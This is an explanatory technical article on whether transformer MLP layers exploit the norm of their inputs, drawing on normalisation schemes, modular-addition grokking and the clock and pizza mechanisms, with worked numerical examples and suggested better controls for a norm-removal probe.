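# Whether transformer MLP layers use the size of their inputs, and what this has to do with memorisation

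## Background on MLP layers, normalisation and memorisation

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's large language models. It represents each token (a word, piece of a word or other symbol) as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, or feedforward layers), which process each token's vector separately.

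An MLP layer might respond to the direction or the length of its input vector. If a network used length to distinguish its training examples, it might fit them without learning the rule that produced them. Whether trained MLP layers rely on length is also relevant to the common view that they serve mainly as the transformer's memory.

### One token's path through a block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. A single block is enough to show the mechanism. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) writes out the steps for a one-block network whose three input tokens are a number a, a number b and an equals sign. The network gives its answer at the equals sign, so that is the token to follow.

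1. The network looks up a vector for the token and adds a vector for its position. Call the result x.
2. The attention layer takes a weighted average of transformed copies of all three tokens' vectors. Call this x̃.
3. The network adds the two: y = x + x̃.
4. The MLP layer computes ỹ = W₂ σ(W₁ y).
5. The network adds again, and a last matrix turns y + ỹ into one score (a logit) for each possible answer.

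In step 4, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned numbers. The vector y has 128 entries in this network, and W₁ turns it into 512 numbers, one for each "neuron". The nonlinearity σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. W₂ then turns these 512 numbers into 128. A function called softmax converts the final scores into probabilities, and the training loss is low when the right answers get high probability.

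The residual stream is the running vector that starts as x and becomes y and then y + ỹ. Larger models pass it through dozens of blocks, and every layer adds its output to it. MLP layers vary somewhat between models. Vaswani and colleagues also added a learned constant, called a bias, after each matrix. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) uses the gated MLP of Meta's Llama models, where a second linear map of the input multiplies the neurons' values one by one. Large transformers typically have a middle layer four times as wide as the vector, according to Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023) in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*.

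### Norm and direction

The norm of a vector is its Euclidean length. The vector (3, 4) has norm √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing it by 5 gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). The vector (6, 8) has the same direction but norm 10, while (4, 3) has norm 5 but a different direction. A layer that used only direction would give the same output for (3, 4) and (6, 8), and a layer that used only the norm would give the same output for (3, 4) and (4, 3).

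Adding vectors can change both norm and direction. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have norm 5, but adding them gives (6, 0), which has norm 6 and a new direction. So none of the five steps above fixes the norm of y. At the equals sign, x is the same for every sum because the token and its position never change. All the variation in y comes from the attention output, which is longer when the vectors it averages are long and point the same way. The norm of y can therefore differ from one pair (a, b) to the next, and that difference reaches the MLP layer.

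### Normalisation

Most transformers used in practice remove this variation before the MLP layer. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed the method, LayerNorm, as a way to stabilise and shorten training. For a vector z whose entries have mean m and variance v, the usual form in transformers is

LayerNorm(z) = γ · (z − m) / √(v + ε) + β

The gain γ and the bias β hold one learned number for each entry of the vector, and they are the same for every token. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that subtracting the mean was dispensable. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square of the entries instead. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) gives it in the form that current code uses:

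RMSNorm(z) = γ · z / √(mean of the squared entries + ε)

With the gain at 1 and ε ignored, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, about (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying any vector z by a positive number c multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by c, so c cancels. LayerNorm also removes this scaling and sends both vectors to (−1, 1). It would do the same to any pair whose second number is larger, because subtracting the mean also changes the vector's direction. With 128 entries, this subtraction removes only one dimension out of 128.

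The gain stretches some entries more than others, so the output's length can vary with the input's direction, though this does not make it depend on the input's norm. The norm cancels exactly only when ε is zero. Dinan and colleagues note that the normalised entries then have a mean square of exactly 1, and nearly 1 when ε is small enough. For LayerNorm without gain and bias, the mean square is v / (v + ε), where v is the variance of the input's entries. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, this is 0.999999. The output shrinks noticeably only when the variance falls to around 10⁻⁶, so the norm has a noticeable effect only for very short vectors.

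Dividing a vector by its root mean square, as RMSNorm does, also leaves it with a different length than dividing it by its norm. For a vector with d entries, RMSNorm gives a length of √d, about 11.3 at width 128, while dividing by the norm gives a length of 1. The direction is the same, but the difference in length can affect performance. When Zhang and Sennrich tried both in a recurrent translation network, RMSNorm scored 22.4 on a standard quality measure and division by the norm scored 20.7, below the 21.7 of the network without normalisation.

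Designers also have to choose where the normalisation goes. The original transformer used Post-LN, which normalises the residual stream after each addition. Pre-LN normalises only the copy that enters a layer and leaves the stream unchanged. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) explained that Post-LN is delicate to train because the gradients near the output are large at the start, so training needs a warm-up period of very small steps. Their German–English translation model had a BLEU score of 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it. Pre-LN did not need warm-up. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes Pre-LN as prevalent and Post-LN as superseded. A newer arrangement, used in Google's Gemma 2 among others, normalises both the input and the output of each layer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) named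 it in *Peri-LN*.

| Placement | Stream after the MLP layer | What the MLP receives | Norm of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | y + MLP(y) | y with its own norm | Free to vary |
| Post-LN | Norm(y + MLP(y)) | A normalised vector | Reset after every addition |
| Pre-LN | y + MLP(Norm(y)) | A normalised vector | Free to vary |
| Peri-LN | y + Norm(MLP(Norm(y))) | A normalised vector | Free, but each addition has a standard size |

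In every row but the top one, the MLP layer has almost no access to the norm of the residual stream. Whether MLP layers use that norm is therefore clearest in networks without normalisation, which are mostly small research models. In a Pre-LN model, the norm still matters outside the MLP layer, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a short residual vector more than that of a long one.

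### Modular addition and grokking

The usual research model learns modular addition. Given a and b, it must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, so the answer is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-block transformer without LayerNorm on a random 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the symbols shows that 50 comes after 49. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who began this line of work with *Grokking*, compare the task to a Sudoku because the network is given part of a table and must fill in the blanks.

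Power and colleagues also discovered and named grokking, the effect that made the task popular, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. On division modulo 97, with half the table for training, their network answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps, but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. In Nanda and colleagues' set-up, generalisation comes after roughly 10,000 passes through the data, and only with regularisation such as weight decay, which steadily pulls all the weights towards zero. This requirement is not universal, since Power and colleagues produced their million-step example without weight decay.

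The finished network is unusually well understood. Nanda and colleagues found that it places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles, and going past the top of the dial takes care of the remainder. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and does the same for b. From these it computes cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) by the school identities, for instance

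cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The score for each candidate answer c is then a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), and it is largest when c is correct. The network examined most closely uses five values of w.

These sines and cosines are learned features, meaning quantities that the network computes from its input in a form that later layers can use. They express the rule of the task, since they work for pairs outside the training set. In this idealised form, the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)) lies at distance 1 from the origin for every a, so only its direction distinguishes one number from another.

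### What counts as memorising

Before it groks, the network gets its training sums right and the others wrong. Researchers call this memorisation because the network has fitted particular examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. The word makes sense here because the network could instead have learned a method that also works on other sums. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that returns the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰. We can't tell from the output alone whether the model stored the string or did the arithmetic.

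With arbitrary facts, by contrast, success means memorising. Dong and colleagues had transformers learn 512² = 262,144 random key-value pairs, with 512 possible values, so each value takes 9 bits to specify. No pair helps to predict any other, so there is no rule to learn and no held-out set to test on. Much of what people want from a language model, such as dates and the capitals of countries, is closer to this task than to addition.

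Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, compared how long small transformers took to generalise on modular division with how long they took to fit random answers with the same information content. By their measure, storing the 3,830 training examples one by one would take about 26,000 bits, while the rule can be written in one line. Larger models fitted the random answers faster, and the delayed generalisation known as grokking appeared at roughly the model size where memorising became faster than generalising. Below that size, networks generalised at once even when they had room to store the whole training set, so the capacity to memorise does not prove that a network will use it when a rule is available.

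In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues use "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under changed conditions. For example, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them passes an ordinary test, because the test photographs also have grass in them, but fails on a cow at the beach. A network that fits its training sums but fails on unseen ones would also fail a standard test, so Geirhos and colleagues would call this overfitting. The term is looser in work on grokking, where a scale-based shortcut is any way of lowering the training loss that depends on the norms of vectors and bypasses features that express the rule.

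Singh and colleagues cited Dong and colleagues for the premise that MLP layers mostly memorise. This is stronger than the cited paper's own summary, which says attention also contributes. They then tested whether an MLP layer might memorise through a shortcut that uses the norm of its input, by recomputing the training loss during training with the norm of every MLP input removed. However, the evidence for the premise comes largely from random pairs, while the test uses modular addition, which follows a rule. MLP layers could be the main store for arbitrary facts and still fit sums in some other way.

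## What theory says an MLP can do with the size of its input

The simplest kind of MLP layer uses ReLU and has no biases. Multiplying a number by a positive c never changes its sign, so ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), and for the whole layer

MLP(cy) = W₂ ReLU(c W₁ y) = c W₂ ReLU(W₁ y) = c MLP(y)

Such a function is homogeneous of degree 1. Doubling the input doubles the output and leaves its direction unchanged.

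For example, let one neuron compute ReLU(y₁ + y₂) and another ReLU(y₂ − y₁), and let W₂ pass both values on unchanged. The input (3, 4) then gives (7, 1), and (6, 8) gives (14, 2).

The network adds this output to the residual stream, which becomes (3, 4) + (7, 1) = (10, 5) in one case and (20, 10) in the other. Doubling the stream doubles every logit, which makes softmax more confident but doesn't change the top answer. Singh and colleagues' equations for their one-block network contain no biases, so in the network as written, two MLP inputs with the same direction always lead to the same answer, and the norm affects only the confidence.

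This changes if an experimenter rescales the MLP's input and leaves the stream alone. Suppose the two entries of the stream are the scores of two possible answers. Without rescaling, the first answer wins by 10 to 5 and by 20 to 10. Dividing each MLP input by its norm turns both inputs into (0.6, 0.8), and the MLP then outputs (1.4, 0.2). The totals are now (4.4, 4.2) and (7.4, 8.2). For the input (6, 8) the second answer now wins, because the MLP's output has the same direction as before but is too small to outweigh the stream.

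In trained modular-addition networks, the residual stream's direct contribution to the logits is small. Nanda and colleagues found that their network made no significant use of the path around the MLP. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 similar networks, and in most of them this path accounted for less than 3% of the variance of the logits. Because the stream contributes so little, moderate rescaling of a bias-free MLP's input would mainly change the network's confidence. But if the input has a norm of 20, dividing by that norm makes the MLP's output 20 times smaller, and the stream's contribution may no longer be small by comparison.

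### Biases, smooth nonlinearities and gates

Most MLP layers are not exactly homogeneous. The table shows what happens to the two-neuron layer when its design changes. Before the nonlinearity, the neurons have the values 7 and 1 for the input (3, 4), and 14 and 2 for (6, 8).

| Layer | Output for (3, 4) | Output for (6, 8) | Second entry as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (7, 1) | (14, 2) | 14.3%, then 14.3% |
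| ReLU, bias of −1.5 on the second neuron | (7, 0) | (14, 0.5) | 0%, then 3.6% |
| GELU, no bias | (7, 0.84) | (14, 1.95) | 12.0%, then 14.0% |
| Gated, no bias | (49.0, 0.73) | (196.0, 3.52) | 1.5%, then 1.8% |

A bias gives the layer a fixed quantity to compare its input with. With a bias of −1.5, the second neuron computes ReLU(y₂ − y₁ − 1.5), which is off for (3, 4) and on for (6, 8), so along this direction it detects whether the norm exceeds a threshold.

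*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2023) prints the weights of a small network that adds modulo 59, so we can see the effect of biases in a trained layer. One group of 44 neurons reads a single pair of input features. All 44 have positive biases, between 0.085 and 0.273. If the pair of features has a length below 0.05, these biases outweigh the inputs in every neuron, so all 44 are on, ReLU has no effect, and the group computes a linear function plus a constant. For longer inputs, some neurons switch off, which restores the nonlinearity that the network needs for its task.

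GELU, the smooth nonlinearity used in GPT-2, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It is close to ReLU for large inputs and close to x/2 near zero. Homogeneity fails mainly in between, where doubling the input from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.84 to 1.95.

A gated layer multiplies two quantities that both grow with the input. The Llama version uses SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) for one and a linear map for the other. The table assumes both use the same weights. SiLU(x) is almost equal to x when x is large, so doubling a large input roughly quadruples the output. With ReLU in place of SiLU, scaling the input by c would scale the output by exactly c², so the output would keep its direction while its size grew faster than the stream.

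### What gets past LayerNorm

LayerNorm removes the norm before any of these effects can occur. Multiplying its input by c has the same effect as dividing the tiny constant ε by c², so LayerNorm(cx) and LayerNorm(x) differ noticeably only for very short vectors.

A ReLU layer divides its input space into regions. Within a region the same neurons are on, and the layer acts as one linear map plus a constant. Without normalisation, a vector can cross into another region just by growing, as (3, 4) does in the row with a bias. *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, an online post about interpreting transformers, explains that growing cannot move a vector into another region in a Pre-LN model, because LayerNorm sends every vector along a given direction to the same point.

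*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) shows that no gain or bias can restore the component that LayerNorm removes when it subtracts the mean. A gain or bias cannot restore the original norm either. Once normalisation has made two vectors identical, no later step that receives only the result, including the MLP, can separate them.

A reader commenting on the post pointed out that the argument applies only to the residual vector as a whole, not to the separate directions that make it up. Doubling one component while the others stay the same changes the vector's direction, and LayerNorm preserves that change. If one component is constant, its size after LayerNorm can even reveal the length of the rest.

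Suppose the stream has a third entry that is always 10. The vectors (3, 4, 10) and (6, 8, 10) have norms 11.2 and 14.1. Dividing by these norms gives (0.27, 0.36, 0.89) and (0.42, 0.57, 0.71). The constant entry has a smaller share of the longer vector, and from that share t an MLP could work out the length of the other two entries as 10 √(1/t² − 1), which gives 5 and 10. (This example leaves out the subtraction of the mean, which does not close the leak in general.)

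Such constants are common. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) points out that the output biases of GPT-2's attention and MLP layers add the same vectors to the residual stream whatever the input, which reduces the original input's share of the stream. The fixed vector x at the equals sign in the modular-addition network is also such a constant. Normalising y = x + x̃ removes the norm of y, but x's share of the normalised vector still carries information about the length of the attention output x̃.

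The same constant weakens the conclusion about homogeneity. Each neuron receives W₁x + W₁x̃, where W₁x is a fixed number for that neuron and acts as a bias even in a layer that has none. The MLP is homogeneous in y but not in x̃, so doubling the attention output can change the direction of the MLP's output and the network's answer.

The size of embeddings can also affect the MLP through attention, if attention reads unnormalised vectors. Longer embeddings give larger differences between attention scores and so sharper attention weights, which changes the mixture of tokens that the MLP receives. The difference in norm becomes a difference in the direction of the MLP's input, which normalising that input cannot remove.

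### Three things that "exploiting magnitude" can mean

A network's weights may suit only the usual norm of its inputs. Suppose every MLP input has norm 20 and the right answer's logit is 10 higher than each of the other 112. The loss is then ln(1 + 112e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.005. If the logits come almost entirely from a bias-free MLP, dividing every input by 20 reduces the lead to 0.5 and raises the loss to 4.23, close to the 4.73 of random guessing. The network still gets every answer right, and the norm never distinguished one example from another. An experimenter can detect this dependence by giving all inputs one common norm and varying it. A network that depends only on the usual norm will have a low loss when the common norm is close to 20 and a high loss when it is 1.

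Norms can also differ between examples, and the network may use these differences as information. One can test this by keeping each input's direction and either giving every input the average norm or swapping norms between examples at random. If the loss rises, the differences mattered. Comparing the effect on training and unseen examples then helps show what the differences were for, since those that serve only to memorise should matter only on the training examples.

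A related question is whether the norm contains any useful information. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) compares probes, small models trained to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from a language model's residual vectors. The best probe found 77.6% of the grammatical links from the raw vectors and 77.4% from the same model's vectors after LayerNorm. The gap exceeded 1.5 percentage points only in the deepest layers, where norms grow sharply. In this model, the norm seems to add very little information about syntax, though it might hold information about something else.

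Finally, a network that already has the right answers can lower its loss by making its vectors longer. If the right answer's logit leads by 5, the loss is 0.56, and doubling all the logits lowers it to 0.005 without changing any answer. This is one reason logits may keep growing during training. If this is happening, the loss should fall while accuracy stays constant, and dividing all the logits by one well-chosen number should remove most of the difference between an earlier and a later version of the network.

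Singh and colleagues' normalised-input probe sets every MLP input's norm to 1. This removes the norm's usual value, its differences between examples and any growth in it, so a rise in loss under the probe could come from losing any of the three.

### The Fourier solution, the clock and the pizza

Modular addition is a good place to apply these distinctions because researchers know what the trained networks compute. In the Fourier solution, the score for each candidate answer c to a + b mod 113 is a sum of terms cos(w(a + b − c)), one for each frequency k, with w = 2πk/113.

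One frequency would be enough in principle, but the right answer would barely outscore its neighbours. With frequency 1 and a sum of 22, 22 scores 1 and 23 scores 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, 22 scores 5 and 23 scores −1.97, because the five waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it.

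Zhong and colleagues found that networks can reach such scores in two ways. One is Nanda and colleagues' method, which they call the clock. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplying features of a by features of b. Attention can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that depend on other vectors. The result lies on the edge of the circle for every pair, so its length is always 1.

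The alternative, the pizza, needs no multiplication and works inside the circle:

1. The network averages the two points. The result is cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
2. The MLP doubles the angle, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). It can do this with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons produce an absolute value because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).
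3. The score for the answer c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

All pairs with the same sum have averages on one line through the centre, and the MLP has to find the line. The name comes from the narrow slices of the disc around these lines.

The extra factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is the length of the average, and the MLP's output keeps it because of homogeneity. In Yip and colleagues' analysis, every neuron at a given frequency has the same factor inside its ReLU, so the factor can be taken outside the sum over neurons. The remaining sum is over neurons with evenly spread phases, and it approximates an integral equal to ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)). The error of this approximation was between 3% and 5% for the four frequencies of their main network.

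*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a network with 512 ReLU neurons, no biases and no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. Single neurons give noisy answers, but the errors cancel because the phases are evenly spread.

Zhong and colleagues linked the pizza to constant attention, where every token gets the same weight, and the clock to ordinary trained attention. When they kept only one circle of a constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variation in its logits and the clock formula 75.4%. But a very wide network with trained attention also learned a pizza. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the others had lines or more complicated curves.

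In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock and pizza networks and examined the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation, and the pairs filled a disc, as averages of points on a circle do, whereas a clock would have put them on the edge. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave nearly the same result for both kinds of attention, and the paper concludes that the clock does not occur naturally.

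Its appendices complicate that conclusion. One of Zhong and colleagues' measures still separates the two kinds of attention fairly well, though with overlap. In networks with trained attention, some neurons contain a term in a + b of the kind a clock would produce, so attention seems to do a little of the multiplication. Still, the disc matters for the question of norms because, if it is the usual pattern, the MLP in an ordinary small transformer receives inputs whose length depends on a − b.

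This dependence comes from adding the two points, and the task does not require it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that place the vectors for a and b side by side. The MLP then receives (cos wa, sin wa, cos wb, sin wb), whose norm is √2 for every pair. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU layer without biases can solve the task in this form. If each neuron has independent random phases for a and b, the probability that the network answers correctly approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. Averaged over the phases, the scores do not depend on a − b.

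### Three pairs that sum to 22

The effect on individual sums is easiest to see with p = 113 and the single frequency 1. The pairs below all have the answer 22, because 96 + 39 and 67 + 68 are both 135, and 135 − 113 = 22.

| Pair | cos(w(a − b)/2) | Average of the two points | Length | Average divided by its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 12) | 0.998 | (0.817, 0.573) | 0.998 | (0.819, 0.574) |
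| (96, 39) | −0.014 | (0.011, 0.008) | 0.014 | (0.819, 0.574) |
| (67, 68) | 1.000 | (−0.818, −0.574) | 1.000 | (−0.819, −0.574) |

The numbers 10 and 12 are close together on the circle, so their average lies near the edge, while 96 and 39 are almost opposite each other, so their average lies near the centre. Both averages point the same way. The cosine factors of the two pairs have opposite signs, but the half-angle w(a + b)/2 also differs by half a turn because 96 + 39 exceeds 113, and the two reversals cancel. The average of 67 and 68 points the opposite way, and the MLP uses absolute values to treat such opposites alike.

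In a pizza network, the right answer's lead over every other answer is proportional to the length of the average, so the lead is about 72 times smaller for (96, 39) than for (10, 12). Zhong and colleagues call such nearly opposite pairs the method's Achilles' heel, because a small disturbance can change the answer.

Dividing by the norm fixes this in the one-frequency case. The pairs (10, 12) and (96, 39) become the same vector and get the same scores. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) lists suppressing variations in magnitude as one of the things an unconstrained network has to learn for this task. Normalisation suppresses them from the start. But dividing by 0.014 also multiplies any error in the average by 72.

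Normalisation would also make memorising much harder. Without it, the direction of the average gives the sum and the length gives the distance between a and b on the circle, so together they identify the pair, apart from its order. The norm doesn't help a network compute the sum, but the network would need it to treat each training pair as a separate case. After normalisation, the 12,769 pairs fall on 226 points, two for each answer. With 30% of the pairs in the training set, each point has about 17 training pairs, and a network that fits them will also be right on the unseen pairs at the same point.

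Much less of this holds when the network uses several frequencies. If it also uses frequency 2, the lengths of the averages on the two circles are 0.998 and 0.994 for (10, 12), and 0.014 and 1.000 for (96, 39). Dividing each pair's combined vector by its norm gives 0.709 and 0.705 in the first case, but leaves 0.014 and 1.000 in the second. The combined vectors now have the same length, but the first circle's average is still close to zero for (96, 39), and the ratio between the two lengths still depends on how far apart a and b are. A network with five frequencies has five such lengths, and normalisation removes only one number, the overall length. Even that can still affect the normalised vector because of the constant vector at the equals sign.

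Trained networks can compensate for their dependence on the length of the average. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network got only 32.8% of the answers right when a single circle was kept, but more than 90% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Yip and colleagues found that most neurons in their pizza network also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds to the right answer's score precisely when the main average is short. As a result, the clock formula, which has no length factor, explained 98% of the variance of the network's logits, while the pizza formula explained only 86%. For the part of the output that comes from absolute values alone, the clock formula explained 85% and the pizza formula 99%. The MLP's main calculation therefore depended heavily on the length of the average, but a second calculation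 largely cancelled that dependence.

These networks had also learned the rule, since every run that Zhong and colleagues classified as a clock or a pizza reached 100% accuracy on the fifth of the pairs held out from training. An MLP can therefore depend on the norm of its input without memorising anything. In a pizza, the variation in norm is a side effect of averaging, and giving every input the same norm should help the weakest cases. In a memorising network, removing the differences in norm would instead make the training answers worse. We cannot use the circles to test whether this happens before grokking, because the network has not fully formed them by then.

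## How a small transformer's MLP reacts when input size is removed

Singh and colleagues' normalised-input probe does not need fully formed circles, so it works at any stage of training, including before grokking. Their networks have the same design as Nanda and colleagues', with four attention heads, and learn the same task from the same share of the pairs, 30%.

The network trained for 10,000 epochs, updating its weights once per epoch using all the training pairs. The optimiser was AdamW, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1.0. AdamW adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients.

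### The probe and its result

The probe uses a network without LayerNorm. At each training step, Singh and colleagues did the following:

1. They ran the training pairs through the network as far as y, the residual vector at the equals sign after attention.
2. They replaced MLP(y) by MLP(y/‖y‖), where ‖y‖ is the norm of y. Every MLP input then had norm 1 and kept its direction.
3. They calculated the training loss from the result and recorded it as "SR-train".
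4. They updated the weights using the ordinary loss only, so the network never learned to work with inputs of norm 1.

The probe loss was much higher than the ordinary training loss. It rose while the network was memorising, when the ordinary training loss was near zero and the test loss was high. It fell when the test loss fell.

Singh and colleagues took this to imply strong sensitivity to scale "instead of feature directions" and treated it as evidence of a shortcut. But they never tested sensitivity to direction. One could do so by keeping each input's norm and giving it the direction of another example. The loss would probably rise a lot, since direction carries nearly everything the network has computed about a and b.

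The norm also allows only a limited kind of shortcut. In the bias-free network the paper defines, the norm affects only the network's confidence, so it can't be used to distinguish two sums.

### Why the loss can rise when norms carry no information

Without biases, MLP(y/‖y‖) equals MLP(y)/‖y‖, so the probe divides the MLP's output by the norm of its input. Suppose there are two possible answers and every MLP input has norm 5. The residual path around the MLP contributes −1 to the right answer's lead, and the MLP contributes +4. The total lead is 3, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻³), or 0.049. Under the probe, the MLP's contribution falls to 0.8, so the total lead is −0.2, the loss is 0.80, and the answer is wrong. Yet every input had the same norm, so the network could not have got any information about the examples from the norms.

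If the residual path contributes nothing, the correct answer's lead falls from 4 to 0.8 and the loss rises from 0.018 to 0.37, but the network still answers correctly. This is closer to Nanda and colleagues' result, where removing the path left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss only from 0.00000024 to 0.00000091. They ran this test after grokking, so the path may matter more while a network is memorising.

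Training accuracy under the probe would help to separate these cases. If the MLP has no biases and the residual path contributes nothing, the probe cannot change any answer. On correctly answered examples, the right answer then remains the most probable one, so the probe loss cannot exceed that of uniform guessing, about 4.7. A higher loss on these examples, or a drop in accuracy, would mean that the residual path or biases were involved.

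The MLP may have biases, in which case shrinking its input can change the direction of its output as well as its size. Nanda and colleagues list biases for both of the MLP's matrices but leave them out of the network's equations. Singh and colleagues adopted the same set-up, and their equations might also leave out the biases.

A simpler possible explanation for the rise and fall of the probe loss is that only the norm of the inputs changes. Suppose the MLP gives the right answer a lead of 15 over each of the 112 others throughout, so the ordinary loss stays at about 0.00003. If the inputs have norm 10, the probe cuts the lead to 1.5 and the loss is 3.26. If their norm later shrinks to 3, the lead under the probe is 5 and the loss falls to 0.56.

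Weight norms do follow this kind of path. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) reports the combined norm of a small MLP's weights as it trained on addition modulo 59. The norm rose during memorisation, peaked near step 340 and then fell under weight decay, and the network grokked during the fall. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the sum of squared weights fell gradually after memorisation and then sharply as the test loss dropped. Larger embedding and attention weights would tend to make the MLP's inputs longer. Singh and colleagues plot the probe loss but not the norms they divide by, so their results neither confirm nor rule out this explanation.

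### Better controls

Giving every input the average norm, or swapping norms between examples, would be more informative than setting every norm to 1. The table compares these tests in three invented cases, each with two possible answers.

In the first row, every input has norm 5, as in the example above. The other rows each have two examples, with norms 2 and 8. In the second row, the MLP gives the right answer a lead of 0.8 times the norm, so the norm affects only confidence. In the third row, the two examples have the same direction but different right answers. A layer with biases gives the first answer a lead of 4(5 − norm)/3, so it favours that answer for short inputs and the other for long ones.

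| Case | Ordinary loss | Every norm set to 1 | Every norm set to 5 | Norms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every norm is 5 | 0.049 | 0.80 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Norm affects only confidence | 0.093 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 0.093 |
| Norm decides the answer | 0.018 | 2.67 | 0.69 | 4.02 |

Setting every norm to 1 raises the loss in all three cases. The other two tests raise it only when the answer depends on the norm. In the second row, using the average norm lowers the loss, because the loss falls more on the example with the short vector than it rises on the other example.

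The swap test can still give a misleading result if the residual path affects the output. For example, if this path subtracts 0.2 per unit of norm in the second row, swapping norms only at the MLP's input raises the loss from 0.14 to 0.35, because the MLP's output no longer matches the size of the residual vector. Swapping the norm of y in both the residual stream and the MLP's input avoids this.

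Unseen pairs can also help test whether the probe mainly reduces confidence. Before grokking, the network is often confidently wrong about these pairs. If a wrong answer leads by 4, the loss is 4.02, and cutting the lead to 0.8 lowers the loss to 1.17. A probe that mainly reduces confidence should therefore raise the training loss and lower the test loss during memorisation.

One could also run the average-norm test on only the memorised part of the network's answers, to see whether that part depends on differences in norm. Deleting the finished network's key frequencies from the logits would isolate it. Nanda and colleagues call the training loss after this deletion the "excluded loss". It rose between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, as the network gradually moved from memorised answers to the Fourier method.

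Public data would make these tests easier to run. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* includes 400 saved versions of a network with the same width, modulus and fraction of examples used for training, without LayerNorm or biases. The network passed 99% training accuracy at epoch 136 and 90% test accuracy at epoch 10,017. The tests would need more than one training run, because repeating the training with the same seed and data produced a network with five frequencies instead of four. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding errors that grew over 40,000 steps.

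### Moving LayerNorm around the block

Singh and colleagues also trained networks with LayerNorm in different places. This is a stronger intervention than the probe, because the network has to learn without the norm from the start. The attention layer can be normalised in several places. Its queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and its values determine what information each token passes on.

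| Where LayerNorm acts | How quickly the network generalised |
|---|---|
| MLP input | Fastest |
| MLP input and all attention inputs | Second to the MLP input alone |
| All attention inputs | Slightly faster than without LayerNorm |
| Nowhere | Slower than all of the above |
| Value inputs only | Much faster than without LayerNorm, slower than at the MLP input |
| Query and key inputs only | Not within 10,000 epochs |

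The first four rows are averages over five random seeds. How fast a network fitted its training data did not predict how fast it generalised, so LayerNorm did not help simply by speeding up memorisation.

The four main variants all ended up with Fourier features. To track these features, Singh and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings and measured the ratio of variation between frequencies to variation within them. This ratio passed 1 soonest in the networks that generalised soonest. LayerNorm seems to have affected when the network found a solution more than which kind it found.

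When only the value inputs were normalised, the probe loss did not rise during memorisation. This fits the idea that the scale of the MLP's input matters, because normalising the value inputs limits how much the embeddings' norms can affect the MLP. The norm of the MLP's input can still vary, though, because the tokens' vectors point in more similar directions in some pairs than in others.

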